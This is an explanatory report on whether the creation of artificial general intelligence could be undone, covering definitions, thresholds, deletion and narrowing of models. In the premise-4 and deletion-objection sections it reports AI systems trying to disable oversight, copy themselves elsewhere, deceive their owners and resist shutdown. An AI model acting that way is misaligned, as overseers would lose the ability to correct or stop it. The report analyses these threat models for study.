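# Could the creation of artificial general intelligence be undone?

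## The claim that AGI could not be undone, and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual tasks that people can do. Some writers on AI hold that its creation would be irreversible because, once a machine can learn almost anything, nobody could return the world to a state in which each AI system does one limited job. The claim matters mostly for deciding whether to build AGI now or later, since irreversible mistakes seem to call for more care. Its meaning is rather unclear because "AGI" has several competing definitions, "undone" could mean at least four things, and "could not" covers both what is impossible and what people would refuse to do.

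### AGI, narrow AI and the capacity to learn

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), says that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for what became Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book. Under that book's definition, a system must, among other things, be able "to learn to solve new problems" that it did not know about when it was built. This learning requirement is the part of the definition that matters for whether AGI could be undone.

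Narrow AI, traditionally contrasted with AGI, is competent in one limited domain and cannot extend itself to others. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that a top chess program may make moves no human could predict, but it will not do anything except play chess. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), if the context of a narrow system changes even a little, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it performs as well again. Such a system lacks general learning capacity, the ability to acquire new skills in domains it was not built for. *Artificial general intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, treats this capacity as the distinguishing property of AGI.

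Impressive skills do not establish that a system has a general capacity to learn. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successor GPT-5, both old models by now, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which includes the ability to keep learning new information.

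Generality is also distinct from level of skill. Musser, in the September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, compares pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Aguirre sets the bar much higher. What he calls "full" AGI must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, acquire new skills, and carry its abilities into new domains. He says that no single human meets that standard.

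When AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks that it arrived with language models. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, linked its arrival to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and the field has no generally accepted test. The review's most direct evidence about learning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out for itself what the goals are. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. But on the less demanding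 definitions AGI already exists, so the question of whether it could be undone is no longer hypothetical.

### What a trained network is

Almost all current AI consists of neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights. Big models have billions or trillions of them, and training finds good values for them. In Aguirre's illustration, the network receives an image and outputs a probability for each possible label, and its score depends on the probability it gave to the correct one. The training program works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would improve the score, and adjusts the weights a little in that direction. It repeats this with more images a huge number of times. For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next piece of text. Since the text records people doing many kinds of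 work, the network has to learn to do some of that work to predict well, which is how training on a single task can produce a fairly general system.

Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 took between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. Training produces a file of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released for anyone to download, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Copying the file takes almost no computation, whereas training the model again would take an enormous amount, although running the copy still requires powerful hardware.

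The file is also nearly unreadable. No programmer wrote the weights, and nobody can read them like a conventional program, so a developer cannot simply find the knowledge of chemistry and delete it. This is one reason why making a general system narrow is a research problem.

### Four meanings of "undone"

A person who says that AGI could, or could not, be undone may have any of these in mind:

1. Narrowing: developers turn a general system back into a narrow one, which keeps some of its skills and loses its general learning capacity.
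2. Withdrawal: every copy stops running, and every stored copy of the weights disappears.
3. Uninvention: the knowledge needed to build such a system dies out, so that nobody could make another.
4. Restoration: society returns to its earlier state, with people again doing the work and taking the decisions that they had handed to AI.

One of these can succeed without the others. Suppose that a company trains a general system, keeps the only copies of the weights on its own machines and sells access to them. A chain of hospitals comes to rely on the system for reading scans and stops hiring radiologists. After ten years the company ends the service and destroys every copy. Withdrawal is then complete, but nobody has made a general system narrow, because no system is left. The engineers remember how they trained it, their code and published papers survive, and with enough chips they could train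 another. The hospitals still lack radiologists, because the old ones have retired and nobody taught any new ones. (Aguirre counts this kind of dependence, in which human understanding declines as people rely on AI, among the dangers of AGI.) Conversely, every engineer could forget how to train the system while the existing copies went on reading scans.

Evidence about one meaning is therefore not evidence about the others. For example, an experiment showing that a deleted ability returns after a little retraining would be evidence about narrowing, but not about whether the hospitals could manage without the service.

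### What "irreversible" adds

A change is strictly irreversible if no available means could undo it. For example, nobody can recover a burnt letter that had no copy. A change is practically irreversible if it could be undone in principle, but the people able to undo it could not bear the burden or would not agree to it. A modern city could tear up its roads, but we can safely assume that none will. The change at the hospitals in the example is closer to practically irreversible than to strictly irreversible. They could train radiologists again if they could pay for it and get through the years without enough of them.

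The difference matters because practical irreversibility depends on costs and on what people want, and both can change. A government that refuses to reverse a change today may agree after an accident or an election. Anyone who calls a change practically irreversible is therefore predicting what people will do as well as describing machines, and needs some reason to think people would stay unwilling to reverse it.

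Both kinds differ from harm that is permanent although its cause is gone. The makers of thalidomide withdrew the drug, but the children it had injured before birth remained injured. When Aguirre writes that smarter-than-human, autonomous, general AI would "at minimum completely and irrevocably upend society" and at worst end in human extinction, he is describing effects of this sort. Extinction would be permanent even if every computer then stopped working. That is a very good reason to fear a technology, but it does not show that the technology itself could not be removed. Conversely, a technology can be permanent without doing lasting harm, as spectacles are. Restoration, as defined above, requires only that the earlier arrangements return, not that every injury heal. Otherwise no large event in history would count as reversible. Lock-in is a separate concept, meaning an event after which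 far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.

### The argument in numbered premises

No single author appears to make the whole case for irreversibility. The version in this report combines claims from several authors, who were mostly arguing about something else.

1. There is a threshold, a point at which a system gains general learning capacity.
2. A system past the threshold cannot be made narrow again, and abilities that its developers take out come back.
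3. Destroying one system leaves other copies, and the know-how to build more.
4. The system would resist a reversal, or people would not choose one.
5. Therefore, crossing the threshold is irreversible.

The clearest statement of premise 1 is in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay on why it is hard to give an AI the right goals. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with no intermediate cases. The essay compares general intelligence to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computing system model any computation. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness is less capable in kind, not just in degree. Other researchers disagree. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality in levels, and Burnell and colleagues build on a framework that treats intelligence as continuous. If it is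 continuous, there may be no threshold at which a system becomes generally intelligent.

The best-known defence of premise 2 is in the same essay. It argues that in a system below the threshold, developers can remove an ability by suppressing the parts of the network that produce it. An AGI would work around the loss, because it could create new ways of thinking as it went along. The essay compares trying to remove an AGI's talent for deceit but keep its talent for engineering to trying to build a machine that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

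However, this argument covers only the removal of one ability from a system that stays general, and premise 2 is broader than that. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* remarks in passing that destroying the capacity to form new modules "would mean taking the “G” out of “AGI”", which is narrowing. The essay does not call this impossible, but objects that what remained would be of little use for real intellectual work. Premise 2 therefore needs other support if it is to rule out narrowing altogether.

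There is more agreement on premise 3. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* explains that once one model has learned a skill, its owner can make many copies with the same skill, given the hardware to run them. Aguirre's essay adds, in the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, that whoever builds AGI first must also stop competitors, or they will obtain it too. He thinks it is very hard to secure a model against theft by a powerful state, and he notes that a version of Llama 3.1 405B without safeguards leaked before Meta's official release. The chapter also quotes Alan Turing on thinking machines: "There would be no question of the machines dying."

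Premise 4 contains two claims joined by "or". The first is that the system itself would obstruct attempts to undo it. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, and that such AI would very likely behave as though it had goals. Aguirre adds that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running, so a highly competent agent would act to prevent its own shutdown. He reports that evaluators have already seen AI systems try to disable oversight and copy themselves to other locations.

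The second claim does not require AI to resist being turned off. A company whose competitors let AI make faster and better decisions has to do the same or fall behind, and a military commander is in the same position. *Keep the Future Human* says this leads to AI systems being in charge that "can no more be turned off than oil companies", the internet or capitalism. People made all of these and keep them going, and could technically stop them tomorrow.

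The strength of the conclusion depends on which side of that "or" holds. The irreversibility is strict if the system would successfully resist, because nobody would then have the means to reverse the change. If people would merely decline to reverse it, the irreversibility is practical. Someone who doubts the resistance claim but accepts everything else can conclude only that the change is practically irreversible.

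Premise 1 matters less to the argument than its place at the head of the list suggests. Copies, know-how and dependence would accumulate just as surely if generality grew by degrees, though there would be no particular day on which the threshold was crossed. Aguirre accepts much of premises 3 and 4 without such a threshold. He holds that general-purpose AI is already here at various levels of capability, and he grants that a case can be made that systems of human or even expert level could be manageable. The "momentous and irreversible decision" he describes comes later, with the choice to build more powerful and more autonomous systems.

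### The deletion objection

An obvious reply is that owners can delete what they control. The weights are stored in one or more files on disks whose location the owner knows, so the owner can stop the program and overwrite the disks. Once the program stops, the system cannot learn, plan or resist. The owner does not need to understand the weights or separate the dangerous abilities from the harmless ones, so the system could be deleted even if Premises 1 and 2 were both true. If the strict claim is that no AGI, once made, can be removed by any available means, then a single contained system is a counterexample.

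People who hold the premises more or less grant this. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* considers a plan in which developers monitor a network during training, halt the run when general intelligence forms, and keep the still-weak AGI for experiments. The paper does not dispute that somebody could halt the run, but it raises serious doubts about the rest of the plan. It argues that the tools for detecting that moment do not exist, that a weak AGI might need only a little more training to become far stronger, and that people might have a weak AGI in front of them and not notice. Aguirre also concedes that an AI acting against its owners' wishes might pose a fairly minor risk so long as they could still shut it down. He then lists what could prevent a shutdown, including deception by the system and its copying itself out of its owners' reach.

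The objection therefore holds only if the owner knows where every copy is, the system has not escaped, and the owner wants to delete it. A defender of irreversibility must use premise 3 or premise 4 to argue that one of these conditions would fail. That argument is easiest to make when the weights are public, as with Llama, which Meta cannot delete from the computers of people who have downloaded it. It is hardest to make for a new system that is held in one laboratory and that nobody outside depends on yet.

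Even where deletion works, it achieves only withdrawal. The engineers and their rivals keep what they know. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, and he thinks this day might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AGI. If companies and governments had by then committed themselves to a race that none of them could leave, deleting the first AGI would remove one entrant, and the others would carry on.

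## Whether there is a threshold to cross

Premise 1 is that a system gains general learning capacity at a definite point. Most abilities develop gradually, as skill in cooking does. People who think generality is an exception mostly rely on an analogy with computing machines, which do fall into two kinds.

### The jump to universality

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. He proved that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that other machine. Computer scientists call such a machine universal. A pocket calculator is not universal, and adding buttons for square roots and percentages would not make it so. But a machine that can store its results and use them to choose its next step can compute anything that any computer can, given enough time and memory, so later computers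 have added only speed and memory.

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human minds made a similar jump. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls it a "jump to universality" and uses number systems as a simpler example. Some ways of writing numbers run out of symbols when the numbers get large, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. In his view, people are "universal explainers", who can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) reserves the word "thinking" for guessing at an explanation and then criticising the guess. He says chess programs have developed in the opposite direction, since every improvement on Turing's 1948 design has confined the search more narrowly to moves likely to win. He therefore doubts that adding functions to such programs will ever produce generality.

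An AGI would also be a universal explainer, so it would differ from people only in speed and memory, and people could make up that difference with better hardware. Deutsch expects AGI to come in one jump from something much less powerful. His evidence comes mainly from our own species. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he argues that because people are universal explainers and apes are not, the information for this ability must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, so a single idea may be all that is missing. He admits in the book that he can explain little about how the jump happened, and he assumes only tentatively that it was all-or-nothing.

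Thane Ruthenis gives two arguments for a similar view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, the essay behind premise 1. The first is that people can model any mathematical object because they group its parts into larger units. They treat a long run of chess moves as a strategy and a crowd of traders as a market, so even very complicated systems fit into a small working memory. The second is that any agent is smaller than the world it lives in, so it has to summarise the world rather than store it piece by piece. It cannot know beforehand which concepts the summary will need, so anything that copes with arbitrary environments must be able to use arbitrary new concepts.

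In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe. A woman who had forgotten the game, heard the rules again and thought for an hour would easily beat a machine that moves at random. She would not need thousands of practice games, because she could see from the rules that the centre square is a good one. An animal, however, learns whether a new fruit is good by eating it. Ruthenis defines general intelligence as the planning method that accounts for this difference. It can use any concept as soon as the system has formed it, and a planner either has this property or lacks it.

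Another participant in that discussion explains the gap between people and animals more simply. Animals also plan, experiment and form abstractions, but only people have language, which lets each generation build on what the last one learned. On this account the gap opened gradually and required no new mechanism. Ruthenis replies that language would be useless without the planner. They do not agree, and it is hard to see how they could, since humans are the only example and have both language and the planner.

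Neither Deutsch nor Ruthenis thinks a jump would be obvious at the time. Deutsch says that early people had the full capacity but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. Ruthenis similarly distinguishes the moment the mechanism forms from the later moment its effects appear. This makes the view consistent with history but harder to test, since a long period with no visible jump does not count against it.

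### Learners that improve without limit

J. Storrs Hall (2007), an engineer and writer on AI, asks in *Self-improving AI* whether learning machines have a level, comparable to computational universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. This is different from human-level intelligence, because people might build a machine as clever as themselves, and that machine might build another as clever as itself, without either being able to go further.

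When Hall was writing, experience suggested that there was no such level. Researchers had tried for half a century to build programs that kept learning. The most promising, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, worked well at first and then stopped making progress. There was also a theoretical objection. A program that learns quickly does so by making assumptions about what it will find, and the stronger its assumptions, the fewer subjects it can learn.

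On the other side, Hall points to Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that provably finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations. He relies most on the example of science. Individual scientists forget things, cling to their assumptions and die, but the scientific community has repeatedly replaced its assumptions, and there is no apparent limit to what it can learn. He concludes that the universal level exists and that science has reached it, though the average person may fall just short.

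Hall infers that AI systems would have to be as good as research scientists, and form a community, before each improvement could lead to further improvement without limit. If he is right, the threshold applies to a group of systems rather than to any single one. He does not discuss reversal, but an operator could then take the group back below the threshold without changing any of the systems, by running fewer copies or stopping them from sharing results.

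### What is left of "universal" in a finite mind

Turing's machine has an unlimited tape, which no real machine has. Infinitely many programs are too big to run on any given laptop. Strictly speaking, then, nobody has built a universal computer, and the brain is not one either.

A finite machine can still be universal in the conditional sense that only time and memory limit what it can do. Adding memory lets the laptop run a program that did not fit before, but it would not help the calculator, which has no way to use it. Deutsch claims no more than this for people, who can extend their memory with pencils and computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same claim in December 2025 while arguing with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis said that a general system can in theory learn anything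 computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and current AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines".

However, universality in this sense is too easy to achieve to serve as the threshold. Computers with only one instruction are universal, and so is Rule 110, a simple rule for recolouring a row of black and white cells. The participant who disagreed with Ruthenis asks whether the threshold for minds might be just as low, so that the neural networks of 1995 had already crossed it. Ruthenis answers that universality is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which also needs the planner, and that the planner is all-or-nothing because universality is. This does not follow, because an ability can vary by degree even when its prerequisite is all-or-nothing. For example, a person must be alive to play the violin, but violinists vary in skill.

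Hassabis evidently does not regard universality in Turing's sense as sufficient for AGI either. In January 2026, a month after he called AI models approximate Turing machines, he said at Davos that they were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026).

The analogy also fails for a more important reason, which is that a universal computer is given its programs, while a learner has to find them for itself. The learner may never find a solution, even if one exists and is short enough to fit in memory. Skill at finding solutions seems to vary continuously. Very few people could have discovered general relativity, more can follow it with a good teacher, and many give up. A believer in universal explainers has to say that those who give up lack only time, memory or interest, which is possible but hard to check.

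### Whether people are general at all

Deutsch and Ruthenis both start from the premise that humans are general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) rejects that premise. It argues that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that they seem general to themselves only because they cannot see what they are missing. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that beats him. We call him good at chess because we compare him with other people.

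Many researchers reply that a generalist need not be the best at everything (Fast Company, 2025). Hassabis finds it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other on average over all possible problems, so a method can only do well on some problems by doing badly on others. They add, correctly, that a finite mind can represent only a minute fraction of all possible functions. For example, a rule that answers yes or no to each combination of 100 switches is a table with about 10<sup>30</sup> rows. A brain could hold it only if the table had a pattern that allowed a much shorter description, and almost no such tables have one. But when a table has no pattern, there is nothing to learn except the table itself, so failing on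 these problems is not much of a limitation. The theorem rules out a learner that is good at every conceivable problem, but not one that is good at all the problems people meet in a world full of patterns.

The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. It measures this by how quickly the system picks up new skills, which is a matter of degree, so the definition has no natural threshold. Yet a system that met the definition would have general learning capacity, whether or not anyone called it general. The critique is therefore a strong argument against the term "AGI" and the idea of a sharp line, but it does not cast doubt on the capacity that makes people worry about irreversibility.

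### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to settle the question with a formal definition. An agent counts as an AGI only relative to four things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution that fixes how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. Relative to these, it must satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth:

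Pr(score on a randomly drawn task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the passing score and δ is the share of tasks the agent is allowed to fail. The other conditions require the agent to adapt to a task within a limited number of tries, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, cope with small changes, pursue goals, use tools well, accurately judge its chances of success, and respect constraints.

Majumdar then proves that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. He takes an agent that does better on one task than on a second and sets the passing score between its two results. The agent passes under a distribution that contains only the first task and fails under one that contains only the second. By this reasoning no student is well educated, because every student would fail an exam made up of one question they could not answer. The result shows that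 a claim of generality needs a stated range of tasks, but not that the choice matters much among broad ranges.

A further theorem is meant to show that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy the property, but in the proof Majumdar has to mix in a share of failed tasks larger than δ. A system that is allowed to fail 5% of tasks and actually fails 2% would keep the property until someone replaced about 3% of the test with tasks it cannot do.

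The paper's best-known result is that no single algorithm could take the description of any agent and always correctly determine whether it is an AGI. The result rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. Majumdar argues that being an AGI is a property of this kind. A researcher could still prove that one particular agent qualifies. Testing would also remain possible, and 10,000 randomly drawn tasks would normally be enough to measure a failure rate of around 5% to within half a percentage point.

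The proof also has a gap. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks and each run has a deadline, an examiner with enough time could run the agent on all of them.

Even without the gap, the theorem would not be evidence against a threshold. Whether a program will eventually stop is undecidable, yet every program either stops or does not. (Arguments from undecidability to the impossibility of controlling AI belong with premise 4.) Majumdar concludes that there is no event at which a system becomes an AGI unless somebody first specifies the distribution. That is correct under the definition. Once somebody specifies it, there will be a first day on which a system passes, much as there is a first day on which a child is tall enough for a roller coaster. But nothing special happens to the child that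 day, whereas premise 1 requires something special to happen in the machine.

### Effects without a threshold

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could not fail to notice when they had succeeded, and the bomb affected the war immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor expect neither to be true of AGI. Businesses have to develop products, train staff and reorganise before a new technology changes the economy, and this took decades with electricity and computing.

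They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. A model may be able to design a medical experiment, but it cannot run large trials on patients unless people let it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability at which humanity can no longer stay in control. This argument is weaker than the one about diffusion, because it assumes that people will keep withholding power and that a very capable system could not acquire it in other ways. They concede that AI that improved itself without limit might bring discontinuities, but they doubt that this will happen and think that, if it did, it could come well before or well after AGI.

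This view is closer to Ruthenis's than it first appears. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly set aside definitions based on a system's internals, whereas Ruthenis is discussing those internals. All three think that people could build an AGI without realising it. But Ruthenis expects a steep rise in ability once the new mechanism has enough computing power, perhaps within a few steps of a single training run, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden effects, even if ability rises quickly.

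### The models of late 2026

We can now compare these predictions with actual results. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

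The abilities behind these results are very uneven. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that a threshold "has clearly been crossed", but that people still choose the problems, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the answers.

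Language models now contribute novel results, which is awkward for the all-or-nothing view. In 2023 Ruthenis cited the absence of scientific breakthroughs as evidence that the models were not generally intelligent, and argued that they had a huge stock of ready-made patterns but no means of making new ones. Ruthenis also wrote that a system below the threshold would not contribute novel results, that one above it would be an existential threat, and that there was "nothing in-between". If today's models are below the threshold, then a system does not need general intelligence to make major discoveries, and much of the reason for caring about the threshold disappears. If they are above it, they crossed it without anyone noticing. Ruthenis allows for this with the idea of a weak AGI that has yet to grow into its abilities, but then the theory rules out very little.

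Deutsch's standard is more demanding. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The Riemann proof meets only part of such a standard, because mathematicians chose the problem generations ago and nobody has a usable explanation of why the hypothesis is true. Still, the steps are valid and the hypothesis is true, so De Toffoli and Duede go too far in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* when they deny that it is a proof in the full sense because it doesn't give people insight they can share. They are right, though, that finding a proof and explaining it are now separate achievements.

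The length of the proof is also a difficulty for Deutsch's claim that people can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory. A mathematician who read one page an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 85 years to finish 250,000 pages. As Deutsch says, this is only a limit of quantity, but 85 years is longer than a career. He could answer that a good explanation would be far shorter and that somebody may still find it.

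This also poses problems for opponents of a threshold. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to beat general ones at hard tasks, but Claude is a general-purpose model. They could reply that big models may contain specialised parts. Progress was also very abrupt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, notes that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. That would bring about the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor concede. However, even they should expect fast progress in mathematics, because a proof needs no customers, factories or permits.

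Yudkowsky's remark also suggests why the models are so uneven. A computer can check a proof in Lean, so a model can train on reliable feedback, but no program can reliably test whether an explanation is illuminating. If this is right, models improve first at whatever is easiest to test and later at other work. That looks like broad, irregular progress, with little sign of a single mechanism switching on. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the software around it. If the threshold were a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would be below it with the standard test software and above it with the other. None of this refutes a hidden threshold, but the support for premise 1 is currently an analogy and the example of one species, and the visible evidence fits gradual change better.

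### Irreversibility without a moment of crossing

If there is no threshold, the argument for irreversibility can't rest on a single decisive event, but the change may be just as hard to undo. Old English changed into modern English in small steps over a thousand years, and nobody could now persuade English speakers to go back to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, mostly in private companies, so secrets leak and other countries soon catch up. Uninvention therefore becomes less likely every year, whether or not anybody ever builds AGI. Restoration looks more feasible if, as they predict, the economy takes decades to become dependent on AI, because people will have time to notice and to keep some of the old arrangements going. Ruthenis thinks there might be hardly any time between the first weak AGI and a system that nobody can contain. A threshold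 would therefore greatly affect how much warning people get, but would have much less effect on whether they could reverse the change after ignoring that warning.

Gradual change poses its own difficulty because no single step seems worth reversing. The hospitals in the earlier example would lose their radiologists one at a time, by not replacing those who retired, rather than decide all at once to do without them.

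Finally, the idea of a threshold could matter to narrowing in a way its defenders do not intend. If one mechanism made a system general, engineers who found it could try to remove it and leave the rest, but if generality is only the sum of many overlapping skills, there is no such part to remove. Which is closer to the truth depends partly on how networks store what they have learned.

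## Whether a general system can be made narrow again

Premise 2, that nobody can make a general system narrow again, is false if taken literally, because an owner can restrict a system in several ways in an afternoon. But most of these restrictions either leave the general capacity intact or damage the useful skills along with it. It is hard to keep one strong skill, such as reading scans, while removing the capacity to learn anything else.

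### The easy cases

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at successive stages of training, and loading an old one restores the system exactly as it was at that stage. But the result is a weaker general system rather than a narrow one. A language model learns chemistry, law and French together, so a checkpoint from halfway through its training is somewhat worse at all three. The newer weights also remain on disk until somebody deletes them.

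An owner can also freeze the weights, which is standard practice once a model is in use. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the Future Fund's A.I. Worldview Prize, treats this as a safeguard against a takeover. It argues that a frozen network cannot form new memories, so it could not carry out a plan of several stages because it would not know which stages it had finished. But ordinary software can save a list of finished steps outside the network and put it in the next prompt for the network to read. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews systems that keep memory, tools and written procedures outside the weights.

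Another option is to restrict a general system's inputs and outputs. A hospital's software might accept only scans and return only one of twenty diagnoses, so nobody could use it to get help with a tax return. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) would probably count such a system as narrow, because the paper measures narrowness by how much human work it takes to adapt a system to a new setting, not by how capable the system is. By that measure, most current language models are already narrow, because people have to prompt or retrain them again whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. This is a reasonable way to describe products, but whoever holds the weights could remove the hospital's restriction by changing a few lines of software.

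Further training can destroy skills unintentionally. When a network trains for long on a single task, the changes to its weights gradually worsen its performance on other tasks that used the same weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that it happens when the neurons for different tasks are intermixed, so that improving one task disturbs another. An owner could use this effect to narrow a general model by training it on scans until it lost its other skills. However, it is hard to control which skills are lost, and a network that has forgotten French may well be able to relearn it.

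Long training on one task after another can also reduce a network's general ability to learn, as Dohare and colleagues found in 2024 (mentioned in Marosi and Antal, 2026, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*). This is more drastic than losing skills alone, but it is an unwelcome side effect and gives the owner no way to protect one chosen skill.

### Where the capacity to learn is located

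A current system can learn in three places. First, training changes the model's weights, which takes new data and often a lot of computing power. Second, the finished model can learn from its prompt. Given a description of an invented card game and a few sample hands, it can play the game, but its weights don't change and what it learned is lost when the conversation ends. Third, the software around the model can store notes, search for information and run programs, so what the system works out on Monday is available on Tuesday. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows that this software can matter a great deal.

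Besides the easy cases, there are two methods that aim at a permanently smaller set of abilities. Pruning deletes parts of a network in the hope of keeping some skills and losing others. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The various forms of narrowing affect the three kinds of learning as follows:

| Form of narrowing | Learning by further training | Learning from the prompt | Tools and memory |
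|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring a checkpoint | Still possible | Returns to its earlier level | No effect |
| Freezing the weights | Stops while the weights stay frozen | No effect | No effect |
| Restricting inputs and tools | Still possible | Blocked for users, but still in the weights | Blocked while the restriction lasts |
| Training on one task only | Still possible, perhaps slower | May weaken | No effect |
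| Pruning | Still possible | May weaken | No effect |
| Distillation | Still possible for both models | Depends on what the new model copies | No effect |

An owner who froze the weights, removed the memory and restricted the inputs could make the system behave like a narrow one for as long as those restrictions stayed in place. The training program is not part of the model. The program that produced a scan reader could produce a translator from different data, so its generality belongs to the developers and their equipment. At best, pruning and distillation could produce a set of weights that cannot do other jobs without a lot of new training.

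Cutting parts out of a language model tends to remove specific knowledge before general abilities, which is the wrong order for making it narrow. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that shrinking a model harms its recall of facts before its ability to learn from the prompt. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar order by a different method. They estimated how sensitive a model's errors were to each component of its weights, averaged over a large sample of text. Components with high sensitivity were used across many texts, while those with low sensitivity mattered only for a few, such as passages the model had memorised.

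They then deleted the low-scoring components from three layers of a model with 7 billion weights. Before the change, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards, it could recite only 3.4%. Arithmetic fell to between 66% and 74% of its former level, and answering factual questions from memory fell to between 74% and 86%. But the model kept 93–99% of its ability to answer questions when the source was in the prompt, and 95–106% of its logical reasoning. In one test it correctly worked out that three towns had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but wrongly added them up to 220 instead of 260. The deletion did least damage to the model's ability to work with whatever the prompt contains, which a narrow scan reader should lack.

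### A narrow skill that needed broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best AI system in any one domain is now a general one, so the best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking. They investigated whether developers could train a strong narrow system without this breadth and, if not, whether they could extract one from a general system.

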